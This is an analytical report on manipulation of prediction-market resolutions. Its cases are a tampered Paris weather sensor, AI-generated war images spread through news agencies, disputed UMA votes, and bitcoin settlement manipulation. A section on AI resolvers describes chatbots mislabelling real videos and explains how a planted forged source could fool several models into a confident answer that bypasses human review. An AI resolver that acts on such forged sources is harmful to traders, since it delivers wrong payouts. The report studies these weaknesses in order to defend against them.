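Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) gives the most detailed readings for 15 April. The temperature reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and fell to 16.9°C, then rose to 21.9°C in 12 minutes while the humidity dropped sharply. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Kim's *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* describes a similar spike on 6 April, when the sensor's reading jumped to 22°C around 7 p.m. after averaging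 18°C that afternoon.

Members of Infoclimat, a French weather association, flagged both spikes. Mealha's *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?* dates the second to 19 April, but the other accounts agree on 15 April. The later date may come from confusion with the day Polymarket changed the station it used for Paris.

The strongest public evidence against a natural cause is that no other station in the area recorded the temperature spike, according to an analysis by Bubblemaps, a French data firm, cited in NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). The drop in humidity is weaker evidence, because warming air by five degrees without adding moisture lowers its relative humidity by about a quarter, whether the heat comes from the weather or from a person.

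Three Polymarket accounts did particularly well:

| Account | Date | Winning bet | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoaqin | 6 April | High of 21°C | Nearly $14,000 from $735 |
| Hoaqin | 6 April | High other than 18°C | Another $2,200 |
| Jiuzhou | 15 April | High of 22°C | $500 became more than $3,000 |
| xX25Xx | 15 April | High other than 18°C | $21,398 profit from $119 |

DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather* gives the figures for the first two accounts, and NPR gives those for the third. Together, the accounts made about $40,000. Other reports disagree on some details. Kennedy and colleagues say the big winning bet on 6 April was on 22°C, and Mealha puts a user's profit that day at almost €30,000. Betting on the two days' contracts came to about $1.4 million, and each day's total was more than double the usual amount for Paris temperature contracts that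 month.

xX25Xx's result implies an average price of about 0.55 cents per contract. The price was so low because traders were almost certain that the day's high would be 18°C. According to Bubblemaps, the bet was 20 times the size of the account's typical wager. The owner deleted the account after meteorologists ruled out a natural cause.

None of this proves that the account's owner touched the sensor. Someone watching the station's readings could have seen the jump and bought before other traders reacted. An innocent winner might delete an account that was attracting accusations. Polymarket's public ledger should help because it records when each trade took place. A purchase made before the temperature began to rise would be much more suspicious than one made a few minutes later.

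### What Météo-France found

Météo-France's technicians examined the data and inspected the station. The agency then filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with an automated data processing system. It told DL News it had based the complaint partly on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments". This suggests it had evidence beyond the unusual data, but its spokesman declined to give Insurance Journal further details.

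The popular theory that someone used a hairdryer came from online forums, where users also suggested a lighter. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who certifies weather data for insurers, had reported the anomalies to Météo-France. He told DL News that a portable heat source could have produced such readings, so the theory is plausible but unverified.

Police were investigating in late April and had not publicly named a suspect. Polymarket did not respond to reporters' questions. On 19 April it switched its Paris contracts to a station at Le Bourget airport. According to Mealha, it did not cancel the earlier contracts or refund the losing bets.

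People outside Polymarket also rely on the readings. Hallali told Insurance Journal that pilots and air traffic controllers use the station's data for take-offs and landings, and that false data could be dangerous. Some insurance policies pay out automatically based on such readings.

### What the three cases have in common

In each case, a small factual change at one source could decide who won, and there was little time to correct a mistake.

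| | Myrnohrad | Beit Shemesh | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A map | A reporter | A thermometer |
| Decisive detail | Red shading at one crossing | Warhead or intercepted missile | Highest temperature of the day |
| Time limit | 11:59 pm Eastern Time | 48 hours to confirm a strike | End of the day |
| Did the source change? | Yes, for part of a night | No | Yes, for part of two evenings |
| Evidence of a betting motive | Timing and location of the edit | Bettors' demands and offers of money | Timing of the spikes and unusual bets |

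Fabian's report became decisive because there was little other evidence about an explosion that had hurt nobody. As far as the published rules show, the report was not a formally named resolution source.

In all three cases, the false or disputed outcome was at some point extremely cheap to bet on. Yes cost about 0.3 cents in Myrnohrad, and the bet against 18°C in Paris cost about 0.55 cents. With Yes at 99.75% in the missile contract, No should have cost about a quarter of a cent on 15 March, although people who bought earlier may have paid much more. At half a cent, a bet on a false result breaks even if it succeeds once in 200 attempts, ignoring fees and the risk of prison. The price of the contracts therefore does very little to deter manipulation when traders are almost sure of the truth.

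Intent is clearest in Fabian's case, because people demanded a specific change, offered money for it and, in one instance, admitted to a bet. Even there, nobody has publicly established who Haim was or who forged the email. In the Paris case, Météo-France has alleged tampering but has not publicly accused any bettor. ISW has confirmed that someone made an unauthorised edit, but has not confirmed why.

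Better detection of synthetic media would not have prevented the false map or the false temperatures, because the red shading was on ISW's own map and the high temperatures came from Météo-France's own station. Even a perfect record of where the data came from would have pointed to the right organisation. People noticed the problem by comparing the data with other evidence, such as reports from the front or readings from nearby thermometers.

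AI might have been more useful to the people pressuring Fabian. A convincing synthetic voice could have made the caller sound like the lawyer he claimed to be. But the caller would still have had to persuade a reporter who had spoken to the military and seen the video.

### Later disputes

Some later controversies look similar but do not involve a corrupted source. In November 2026, Groupe Amaury, which organises the Ballon d'Or football award, filed a complaint about 12 Polymarket accounts that had made about $200,000 by correctly betting on the exact top five (Halvorsen, 2026, *Ballon d'Or organizer files complaint over Polymarket bets*). A leak would explain those bets without anyone having altered the result.

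French authorities had already ordered a block on internet access to Polymarket in July. They feared that users could lose heavily and that some bets could be manipulated, according to a report in the Slovak newspaper Pravda, *Francúzsko nariadilo zablokovať prístup k platforme Polymarket* (2026). Polymarket challenged the block the following month (Dawson, *Polymarket challenges French gambling regulator’s blocking action*, 2026).

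In another dispute, UMA's token holders decided that the US and Iran had signed a final peace agreement. Bettors who disagreed threatened to sue, according to Ynet's *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket’s Iran deal ruling*. They were contesting a judgement, and there is no indication that anyone had falsified the evidence. But a forger could exploit the voting rules Ynet describes. Each token counts as one vote, so a few large holders can outvote everyone else, and voters on the losing side forfeit some of their tokens to the majority. A voter who recognises a forgery can therefore lose money by voting against it, if people who believe it cast most of the votes.

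## Could a generated image or an impersonated official decide a payout?

No generated image or impersonated official is known to have decided a payout. But in early 2026 AI-generated pictures from Iran reached at least eleven European news outlets, and in 2025 impostors using imitations of US officials' voices contacted ministers and politicians. To decide a payout, a fake would also have to convince whoever resolves the contract and go undetected until the money was paid. How hard that is depends on what evidence the contract's rules allow.

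### An official statement

Accrue's *Netanyahu out by...?* reproduces the rules of Polymarket's contracts on whether Benjamin Netanyahu would leave office as Israel's prime minister. The contracts resolve primarily on official information from the Israeli government. An announcement that he will resign is enough for a Yes, "regardless of if/when he actually steps down". A convincing false announcement would therefore look like the event traders had bet on. The contract for March 2026 drew $104.2 million in trading.

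A forged official statement circulated while that contract was open. On 13 March an X account called "The Kremlin" posted what looked like a screenshot of a message from the prime minister's office, calling rumours about his status unconfirmed and claiming that officials were trying to reach him. Tuquero (2026), in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, found only one version of the screenshot and no news coverage of it. The office's real account had posted about something else that day, so anyone who opened it could see the difference.

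A message from a hijacked account would pass that check, as the false bitcoin announcement on the SEC's account did in 2024. That post was up for only 25 minutes, though, and a proposed result on Polymarket's oracle can normally be challenged for two hours. To decide a payout, a false statement has to go uncorrected through that period, and most officials can issue a denial quickly.

On 16 March 2022, hackers put a fake video on the website of the television channel Ukraine 24, in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, appeared to tell Ukrainians to lay down their arms. The head did not sit naturally on the body, and the voice was too deep. Zelensky posted a genuine video the same day to reject the fake, and the Ukrainian government had warned of such a video two weeks earlier. No Ukrainian unit is known to have surrendered because of the fake.

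The 2025 impersonations of US officials took place in private. According to a State Department cable, someone imitating Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice and writing style contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress in June. A US official told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed and were not very sophisticated. A month earlier, the Wall Street Journal had reported that politicians and executives were receiving messages and calls from someone posing as Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. In some of the calls, the voice sounded like hers. Recipients became suspicious when the caller asked questions that Wiles could have answered herself and, in one case, asked for money.

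A private call can't satisfy a contract's rules. It could still matter if the official who received it repeated the false news in public, because the public statement would be genuine. None of the people contacted is known to have done this.

An official account can also post synthetic media on purpose. Eurovision News Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines* describes a 72-second video on Netanyahu's account in which he appeared to urge Iranians, in Farsi, to overthrow their government. The picture was real, but Netanyahu doesn't speak Farsi and the audio was AI-generated. A detection tool that flagged the video would have been right about the audio, but for a contract on what a leader has announced, it matters more that the message came from the prime minister's account.

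A denial that came after the payout would probably be too late, because the Netanyahu rules contain no provision for taking money back when an announcement turns out to be false.

### Maps and satellite images

When a contract settles on a specialist map, a fake normally affects the payout only if the mapmaker believes it. The false advance in Myrnohrad did not require this because someone edited the map directly. An outsider would need to give the mapmaker misleading evidence, such as a satellite image of damage or a video of soldiers in a town.

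Taipei Times (2026) reported that Tehran Times, a state-aligned newspaper, had posted "before" and "after" images of US radar equipment supposedly destroyed at a base in Qatar during the war that the US and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Researchers found that the second image was an AI-altered version of a Google Earth picture of a base in Bahrain, taken from the previous year. However realistic the damage looked, an analyst could have found that the image showed the wrong base by comparing it with older pictures of the one in Qatar.

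That comparison works less well when someone adds fake damage to a real satellite image. The analyst Brady Africk told AFP, in a report carried by Dawn, that many of the manipulated images had odd angles, blurred details and invented features, but that others looked like real satellite images with damage added by hand. Everything in such a picture except the damage would match the archive. An analyst would need a recent image of the same place from another source to expose it, but The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that real satellite imagery was disappearing from public view during the war.

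No mapmaker is known to have moved a front line because of an AI-generated image. Comparing two maps would not reveal an error if both teams had relied on the same false video. The teams might correct their maps within a day, but in Myrnohrad that was too late to stop the payout.

### A consensus of news reports

Many contracts allow "a consensus of credible reporting" to decide the result, as a fallback or alongside an official source. This keeps out most of what people see on social media. Sokhal's *Missiles That Never Flew* cites a BBC Verify journalist who said that AI-generated fakes, including videos of missiles striking Tel Aviv and of panicked crowds at its airport, drew millions of views in the first two weeks of the Iran war. The view counts don't show how many people believed the videos. Under a consensus rule, the videos would count only if credible outlets repeated them.

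Some fakes did get into credible outlets. Baig and Kietzmann (2026), in *Fact check*, traced a set of pictures to SalamPix, an Iranian photo agency that supplied them to the French agency Abaca Press. Abaca distributed them to the databases of several larger agencies. The German news magazine Der Spiegel got its picture through three of these (dpa Picture Alliance, ddp and Imago Images). The Dutch broadcaster RTL used three AI-generated pictures from ANP, the largest news agency in the Netherlands. Deutsche Welle, the German broadcaster that published the investigation, had also used SalamPix images, and The Decoder's *Iranian propaganda images made with AI* lists eight more German outlets, including Die Zeit and the Süddeutsche Zeitung.

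Eleven reputable outlets ran the picture, but their credits all led to a single agency in Iran.

Several of the pictures had obvious faults. In a street scene from Tehran, the writing on a wall was not in any language. In another, a gunman had mismatched feet and was missing part of a hand. The pictures got through because few people checked them closely. German law generally lets news outlets rely on material from established agencies, and Deutsche Welle received an average of 140,000 agency images a day in early 2026.

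Still, there is no sign that a SalamPix picture led any of these outlets to report an event that had not happened. Getting a false illustration into a story about a real war is much easier than getting a newsroom to report a false missile strike, since reporters would normally look for witnesses and call officials. The case shows that copies can pass for independent sources, but it is weak evidence that a picture alone could create a false consensus about an event.

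A small alteration to an image might decide a payout when the contract depends on a detail. The Express Tribune's *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of US-Israel war on Iran* (2026), an AFP report, describes a widely shared picture of a kneeling US pilot facing a Kuwaiti local, which some media outlets published. The event was real, but the image had been "enhanced" with AI. The Beit Shemesh contract depended on whether an explosion came from an intact warhead or the remains of one. An AI tool used to sharpen a blurred image of a fragment could invent the feature that traders were arguing about, even if the user meant no harm.

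The agencies did not begin withdrawing the SalamPix pictures until March, although the caption on the gunman's picture was dated 8 January. ANP removed about 1,000 Iran photos, and other agencies told their clients to stop using SalamPix material. Even a disputed Polymarket contract usually resolves in four to six days, so any contract that relied on the January picture would have paid out long before the withdrawals began.

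### What token holders do with the evidence

When a disputed result goes to UMA's token holders, they have several days to trace a picture's source or wait for a denial, which should be enough to expose a simple hoax. But nothing forces them to vote for the result the evidence supports.

In March 2025, UMA token holders ruled that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with President Trump, although the two countries did not sign one until 30 April. CoinMarketCap's *Polymarket Faces Backlash as $7M Ukraine Mineral Deal Bet Resolves Incorrectly* reports that the implied chance of a Yes jumped from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March. The contract had drawn more than $7 million in trading. Users accused one large holder of casting 5 million UMA tokens through several accounts. Polymarket admitted that the contract had resolved "against the expectations of our users", but refused refunds, according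 to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*. If the accusation is right, the holder used voting power to influence the payout and did not need forged evidence.

A better-documented dispute concerned whether Zelensky would wear a suit before July 2025. He attended a NATO summit on 24 June in a black jacket, a collared shirt and matching trousers. DL News reported that most media outlets called this a suit. Traders holding Yes argued that this settled the matter because the rules relied on the media's judgment. Traders holding No pointed out that the jacket was unusual, he wore no tie, and UMA had decided in May that a similar outfit was not a suit.

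The token holders voted three times. In the first two votes, the winning answer was "no suit yet", which left the contract open because its deadline had not passed. Polymarket Guide gives the results as shares of the tokens voted:

| Disputed proposal | No suit, or no suit yet | Yes |
|---|---|---|
| 25 June | 92.74% | 7.26% |
| 30 June | 94.00% | 6.00% |
| 4 July | 94.55% | 5.44% |

The contract resolved to No on 8 July. Total trading had grown from about $14 million early in the dispute to $242 million. One trader called the result "the biggest scam in Polymarket history" and accused large token holders of manipulating it, according to The Defiant. UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, told DL News that he had seen no evidence of collusion. He argued that token holders want an honest system because a manipulated one would make their tokens worthless. That argument is good for someone who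 only holds tokens, but weaker for a holder who would win more on a contract than their tokens would lose in value.

Majorities above 90% do not show that more than 90% of voters thought the jacket wasn't a suit. Because UMA penalises the losing side, each voter has to predict how the others will vote. Suppose a token holder is 60% sure that Yes is correct but thinks there is a 90% chance that No will win. Voting Yes carries a 90% chance of a penalty and voting No a 10% chance, so a holder who wants to avoid the penalty will vote No. UMA keeps votes secret until polling ends, so nobody can copy a running total, but everyone could see what UMA had decided in May. Traders seem to have reasoned the same way. Polymarket Guide notes that Yes never traded above 20 cents in the final days, despite the press coverage.

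The dispute over the photographs of Zelensky was about what counted as a suit, and nobody claimed the photographs were fake. The token holders voted against the wording most of the press had used, so a forger who got a false story into the news could still lose the vote. But a weak forgery might succeed if it gave voters a reason to expect a particular majority.

These disputes are rare but involve large sums. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026), Wen, Zhou and Huang collected records of 140,582 Polymarket events up to October 2025 and found that users had disputed 558, about 0.4%. Trading in the disputed events came to $972 million. Almost a third were about sports and about a fifth about politics. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) describes a dispute about Polymarket's own business, which led to a vote on whether opening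 the company's US exchange to a small group of testers counted as launching it.

### Genuine videos that people took for fakes

Netanyahu gave a televised briefing on 12 March 2026, his first since the war began. Social media users circulated a frame in which one of his hands seemed to have six fingers, and claimed that he was dead and the video was AI-generated. Tuquero found that Netanyahu had five fingers on each hand throughout the briefing. An AI-generated video had appeared the day before, showing a man who resembled him lying on rubble. The phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six social networks between 9 and 17 March.

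On 15 March Netanyahu posted a video of himself in a café, holding up both hands. NDTV reported that when a user asked Grok, the chatbot built into X, about the video, it labelled the footage AI-generated. Two days later Netanyahu posted another video, in which the US ambassador, Mike Huckabee, greeted him in a corridor. Grok called that one "satirical AI-generated content, not a real meeting clip", according to NDTV.

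Viewers doubted the café video because they thought that the coffee should have spilled and that a pocket in Netanyahu's clothing had moved. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, attributed such oddities to video compression and a vanishing coffee stain to a cut between two shots. Iran's Tasnim news agency, which the Revolutionary Guards run, published a list of supposed signs that the video was fake.

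Forensic analysis did not fully settle the matter either. GetReal Security, a detection company, found no sign of AI in the picture or sound. Two researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results, but established that a screen in the café showed a date in 2026, not 2024 as sceptics had claimed. The most useful evidence came from outside the video. The café posted its own pictures of the visit, and its beams and shelves matched those in a video that a design studio had published six months earlier. Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts 'Proof of Life' Video* (2026) quotes the researcher Alberto Fittarelli, who said that "verifying everything is incredibly exhausting" and that not everyone has the resources to do it.

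Through all this, the contract on Netanyahu leaving office by 31 March stayed at about 4 to 5 cents. CoinDesk's *Polymarket’s 5-cent signal* (2026) treats that price as proof that traders had seen through the rumour. However, one account held nearly 3.8 million Yes contracts bought at 4.7 cents, which would have cost about $179,000. CoinDesk puts the stake at $151,000, which is probably what the position was worth after a reported loss of $26,000.

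The price is weaker evidence than CoinDesk suggests, because a concealed death would not have paid Yes holders. Harry Crane, a statistician at Rutgers University, told CoinDesk that the price reflected only the chance that Netanyahu was "verifiably out of office under these rules". If traders thought a hidden death had a 25% chance of being confirmed by the deadline, a price of 4 cents would be consistent with their believing there was up to a 16% chance that he was dead (0.04 divided by 0.25). Domer, a well-known trader, said publicly that he held No because he doubted that a departure would ever be confirmed, even if it happened.

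Doubt about genuine evidence helps whichever side wins by default. The Netanyahu contract resolved to No unless someone established that he had left office, so dismissing his videos as fake could not make it resolve to Yes. If he had really died or resigned near the deadline, though, opponents could have called the first genuine reports fake, and his departure might have gone unconfirmed until the contract expired. But in a contract on whether a leader will appear in public by a certain date, a genuine video would be the evidence for Yes, and voters who believed Grok's label would wrongly choose No.

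The usual remedy for impersonation, a denial from the real person, is also weaker when a leader is missing. Zelensky could reject the fake surrender in person, but a leader hiding from air strikes may be able to reply only by video, which is the evidence in doubt. And because the Israeli government was the primary resolution source, anyone who suspected it of a cover-up would also distrust the source that decided the contract.

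Kalshi settles at the last price before a death, so the payout can depend on when the person died as well as whether they died. For the contract on Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, that price was about 39.5 cents, whereas Polymarket paid Yes holders the full dollar after Iranian state television confirmed the death. If opposing sides dismissed each other's videos as fakes, Kalshi might struggle to establish when the leader was last alive, and so which price to use.

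### AI models as judges

Grok's mistakes matter more if AI models help resolve contracts. In an account of its work on AI, UMA noted that a partnership between Polymarket and xAI, Grok's developer, had put Grok-powered commentary on contract pages. There is no evidence that Grok's verdicts on the Netanyahu videos appeared there or affected any trades.

UMA also built the Optimistic Truth Bot, which from March 2025 searched for evidence on Polymarket questions and recommended Yes, No, 50-50 or "Too Early". UMA said the bot only shadowed human proposers at that stage, so that developers could measure its accuracy without risking money. Its first version sometimes invented facts. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) gives the bot's accuracy as about 90% in one passage and about 78% in another.

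A later version compares its answers with live Polymarket prices and flags disagreements. This will catch ordinary mistakes, because prices near the end of a contract are usually right. It would work poorly against a false report that also fooled traders, because their trades would push the price towards the false answer and the comparison would seem to confirm it.

In Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development*, an AI resolver was right on 99.7% of sports questions but only 84.3% of political ones. Every contract in that test had more than $100,000 in trading, according to Kota, so there was probably plenty of news about each. There would be much less news for a model to use in resolving a contract about a small town at war.

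Wen and colleagues tested models on harder cases, 259 Polymarket contracts that traders had disputed and UMA had then resolved. The best of five models, DeepSeek V3.1, agreed with UMA in 232 of them (89.6%), and the worst agreed in 71.4%. These figures measure agreement with the token holders, not with the facts, so a model would have been marked wrong for rejecting the minerals result. The researchers also relied on instructions to keep the models from using web pages published after UMA's decision, which may not always have worked. They did not report how often always answering No would have matched UMA.

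In a more informative test, Kota had three models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta each answer 1,189 questions from Kalshi, using the same set of up to ten web sources per question, and compared their answers with Kalshi's official results. The best single model was right 82.4% of the time, and a vote weighted by the models' confidence raised this to only 83.4%. If their errors had been independent, a simple majority of three such models would have been right about 91% of the time. But they tended to fail on the same questions. When DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's was also wrong in 77% of cases.

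Letting the models read and answer each other's arguments produced a worse result, 76.1%. Kota blames confident models that talked others out of correct answers, but the numbers don't support this as the main cause. Only 45 answers changed from right to wrong during the debates, and 43 changed from wrong to right. The debating system got 81 fewer questions right than the simple majority vote, so those 45 changes would explain little more than half of the gap even if each had decided a question. The models had already done worse in the first round, before they saw each other's arguments.

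The models' answers were more reliable when they agreed. All three agreed with high confidence on 47% of questions, and they were right on 97.9% of those. When they split, the majority was right 57.8% of the time. Kota therefore proposes that software resolve the confident, unanimous cases and send the rest to people.

That rule works for honest mistakes, but it might fail against a planted source. All three models read the same pages, and the system gave a government release no more weight than a blog. If a forged page misled all three, they would agree confidently and their answer would skip human review. In one shared error Kota describes, all three models correctly worked out that a budget bill's cuts to Medicaid, the US health programme, would probably exceed $800 billion, but answered No because no source stated that the bill had become law. A false source could have supplied that statement.

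Neither Kota nor Wen and colleagues tested the models against planted sources. Kota suggests adding forged documents to the evidence at different rates and measuring how far accuracy falls. Kota also thinks a forgery might fool two models but not the third, which would send the question to a person. This is possible, but the models often make the same errors, so it is a weak safeguard. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably score higher on the original questions. It is less clear that they would do better with forged evidence, because a model that reads a false document perfectly will still reach the wrong answer unless it also checks where the document came from.

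## How can trading platforms design and police contracts against false evidence?

A manipulator who buys 20,000 Yes contracts at 9 cents pays $1,800 and receives $20,000 if the contract falsely resolves to Yes. If one source decides the result and the manipulator has a 20% chance of corrupting it, the expected payout is $4,000, an average gain of $2,200. If two independent sources must both confirm the event, the chance of corrupting both is 20% of 20%, or 4%. The expected payout falls to $800, and the manipulator loses $1,000 on average.

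The second source adds nothing if it only republishes the first, because fooling one then fools both and the chance goes back to 20%. Even partial copying can make the attempt profitable again. This happens if the second source repeats the first one's errors more than 45% of the time, since 45% of 20% is 9%, the price paid. The eleven European outlets that ran a picture from SalamPix would have looked like ample confirmation to anyone counting outlets.

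Very cheap contracts need the most protection because the chance of success a manipulator needs to break even equals the contract's price. Yes cost 0.3 cents in the Myrnohrad market, so a 4% chance of success would be about 13 times what a manipulator needed. The platform would have to require four independent sources to make the attempt a losing bet.

The example also leaves out the chance that the event really happens. If 9 cents is a fair price for a real 9% chance, the contracts are worth $1,800 without any manipulation, and a 4% chance of a false Yes adds about $728. If the forgery had to fool only one source, it would add $3,640. The second source therefore removes four-fifths of the gain, and the cost of the forgery and the risk of punishment have to offset the rest.

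### More sources, more missed events

Requiring sources to agree means that some real events go unconfirmed. Suppose a manipulator has a 20% chance of corrupting each source, and each source has a 90% chance of confirming a real event in time:

| Confirmation required | Chance of a false Yes | Expected payout on 20,000 contracts | Real events confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source | 20% | $4,000 | 90% |
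| Both of two independent sources | 4% | $800 | 81% |
| Two of three independent sources | 10.4% | $2,080 | 97.2% |
| Two sources, one copying the other | 20% | $4,000 | 90% |

When a contract requires both of two sources to confirm an event, almost one real event in five resolves to No, and a manipulator who holds No contracts has to silence or discredit only one source. Requiring confirmation from two out of three sources harms honest traders less but leaves manipulation slightly profitable.

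A contract can list many sources without requiring any of them to agree. Kalshi's *FOOTBALLGAMEWIN*, a set of terms for football contracts, names eight kinds of source, but the lower-ranked ones only stand in for the league and don't check its result. For a contract on a besieged town, a better rule would require different kinds of evidence, such as a recent satellite image and a report that names its own witness. Someone would then have to trace where each report came from, which takes time and judgement.

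### Waiting, correcting and cancelling

A delay before payout gives other people time to expose a fake. The hijacked SEC account was back under control within half an hour, and the false advance on the Myrnohrad map was gone by morning. At 4% a year, holding $100 for a day costs about one cent in interest. But some fakes, like the SalamPix pictures, outlast any practical delay.

The delay also has to be long enough for the source to explain a correction. ISW removed the false advance overnight but did not publicly disown it until 17 November. After a 24-hour wait, Polymarket would have had a changed map but no way to tell whether ISW had corrected an error or Russia had retreated, and its rules treated the two cases differently. A wait of two or three days would have been enough.

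If trading continues during the wait, people can bet on the resolution itself. Most of the money in the Beit Shemesh contract was bet during this period, while bettors were pressing Emanuel Fabian to change his report. Ending trading at the deadline would limit the sums at stake, but it would also prevent people from selling their positions. Polymarket Guide's *The Market Resolution Process* points out, in discussing a wrongly resolved baseball contract, that a delay only works if someone uses it.

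Kalshi's refusal to count late revisions is sensible for routine adjustments, since statistical agencies revise some figures for months and traders can't wait that long. But a contract could ignore later estimates and still accept a source's retraction, meaning a notice that the original entry was unauthorised or forged, if it comes before payout. Retractions would then be worth money, however, and more people in Fabian's position might receive demands for one.

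If a platform cancels a contract and refunds everyone, the manipulator gets back the $1,800 whose loss was supposed to deter the attempt. Refunds also give traders on the losing side a reason to fake signs of tampering. The platform could withhold refunds from accounts under investigation, if it can identify them.

### Averages, limits and refusals

The Paris temperature contracts depended on the highest reading of the day, so a few warm minutes were enough to change the result. A five-degree jump that lasts 12 minutes raises an hourly average by only one degree. The middle reading of three nearby stations would not change much if someone heated one of them. Either measure would differ from the official daily high that most people recognise, which is a drawback for traders who want a simple question. Polymarket instead moved the contracts to another airport, where they still depend on one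 station.

Position limits cap what a trader can earn from a successful fake. With a limit of 2,000 contracts, the expected gain in the one-source example falls from $2,200 to $220, which may not justify the work and the legal risk. But a trader using ten accounts could regain the full amount, so a limit's effectiveness depends on how well the platform knows who owns each account. Limits also keep out large traders who would correct a false price. Kalshi's rulebook has a rule on position limits.

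Clearer definitions prevent disputes over what a contract means, which are a separate problem from false evidence. The contract on Volodymyr Zelensky's suit did not define "suit", according to Polymarket Guide's *Market Clarifications*, and the dispute over Polymarket's US launch was about what counted as "live". A precise test can make forgery easier if it depends on something as small as one road junction in Myrnohrad, but a test that covers the whole town can be just as clear.

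A platform can also refuse to list a contract that depends on one person or instrument. In June 2026 Kalshi announced a risk score for proposed contracts. One of its six parts, "outcome concentration", raises the score when one individual or a secretive group decides the outcome, and Kalshi may reject less important contracts with high scores. Kalshi treats physical measurements and broad, decentralised processes as lower risk, but the Paris case suggests that this is a mistake when the measurement comes from a single thermometer. None of the six parts measures how easily someone could forge or alter the resolution source.

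Refusing to list contracts that depend largely on one person's decision also has drawbacks. Many people want a forecast of whether a leader will resign, for example, and if a regulated exchange won't list that contract, some of the trading will move offshore.

### The five-minute bitcoin contracts

*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, by David Dai, Ruizhe Jia and Shihao Yu, provides the best evidence on how changing a contract's design affects manipulation. On 12 February 2026, Polymarket launched contracts that paid "Up" holders if bitcoin's price after five minutes was at or above its starting price. A new contract began every five minutes, and each settled on a single reading of Chainlink's price feed, which combines prices from many exchanges.

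The researchers examined 16,073 of these five-minute periods, up to 8 April, alongside trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. In the median period, traders exchanged about 105,000 contracts on Polymarket and $3.15 million of bitcoin on Binance. The study found several signs of manipulation:

- Net buying or selling of bitcoin in the last ten seconds rose by about 50% compared with the months before Polymarket offered any such contracts.
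- The increase was about 3.9 times as large when the contract was close to even odds, where a small push could decide the result.
- The price then partly reversed within ten seconds, by about a quarter in the near-even periods and a tenth in the others. A move caused by real news would normally have lasted.

The researchers then flagged the tenth of periods with the largest final burst of trading relative to the rest of the period. When such a burst went against a side that traders gave at least a 90% chance, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal periods. In the flagged periods, 821 of the 243,155 accounts made $8.2 million, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million and market makers, who continually offer to buy and sell, lost $0.6 million. The 821 accounts roughly broke even the rest of the time.

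These last figures need some care because a large honest order would also move bitcoin's price and overturn some results. The researchers also selected the 821 accounts for having made at least $2,000 in the suspicious periods, so the accounts were certain to look successful. They acknowledge that profit does not directly show intent.

They also considered an innocent explanation that fits poorly: market makers were buying or selling bitcoin to offset the risk of contracts they had sold. A market maker would build up such a hedge during the five minutes and have hardly anything left to hedge when one side is almost certain to win.

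Polymarket then changed the rule, which made a better test possible. From 14 August, after a week with a 30-second average, the contracts settled on bitcoin's average price over 60 seconds. A push in the last ten seconds now moved the settlement price by only a sixth as much. The researchers compared 79 days on each side of the change:

| | Single reading, 20 May–6 August | 60-second average, 14 August–31 October |
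|---|---|---|
| Final-ten-second increase in near-even periods, relative to others | About 3.3 times | No detectable difference |
| Pushes that beat a side with at least a 90% chance | 27.1% | 2.5% |
| Profit of 921 suspected accounts in periods with a large push | $7.4 million | $8,000 |

Successful pushes fell partly because an average also dilutes honest late orders. Profits would have fallen somewhat anyway, since accounts chosen for their past success include some that were merely lucky. The first row is harder to explain without manipulation, because traders stopped concentrating their late orders in the closest contests once doing so was no longer profitable. The researchers found little sign that manipulators had spread their orders over the whole minute instead.

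Longer contracts also helped. When Polymarket's 15-minute contracts settled, the increase in the final ten seconds was only about 7%, with no detectable reversal. In the researchers' model, this is because each order moves the price up or down a step, and a final push matters only if the earlier orders have left the price very close to the threshold. If 30% of orders come from traders who know the asset's true value, buy and sell orders are equal in number 45.5% of the time after two orders, but only about 15% after ten.

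A contract on a yes-or-no event, such as whether a missile hit a town, cannot use an average, but it can require the evidence to last. For example, it could count a town as captured only if two consecutive finished editions of a map show it. Holding up bitcoin's price for a minute costs more than holding it up for ten seconds, because other traders keep selling at the raised price. But leaving a false report online for longer costs nothing extra, so a longer test works only if somebody investigates in the meantime. Extending a contract from a week to a month would not help if a map's colour at midnight on a single day still decided it.

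### Who is trading?

Kalshi now collects employment information from people who want to trade contracts with high risk scores, and uses it to exclude presumed insiders before they trade. In March 2026 it also planned to screen out athletes, coaches and political candidates from contracts on their own competitions, according to DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Publishes Enhanced Market Integrity Rules for US, DeFi Platforms*. These checks could stop a mapmaker from betting on their own map. They would do little against an outsider who forges a press release, because the forger's employment information would not identify them as a risk.

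Polymarket's offshore venue lets people join with an email address or a cryptocurrency wallet, though Polymarket says it asks its highest-volume traders for more information. Polymarket calls the venue "the least anonymous financial market of all time" because every trade is public, but the House Oversight Committee's *Polymarket Prediction Markets Letter* (2026) says platforms' internal records are "the only means by which bad actors can be identified". Both claims are exaggerated, because the bitcoin researchers could follow each account's profits without Polymarket's help but could not tell whether one person owned several accounts.

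Polymarket looks for accounts under common control by comparing their funding sources, the timing and size of their trades, and where they send their winnings. It opens an investigation when at least two independent signals point to the same wallet or market. Kalshi added Nasdaq's surveillance software to its own systems in August 2026, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Kalshi Adds Nasdaq Surveillance Tech for CFTC Oversight*.

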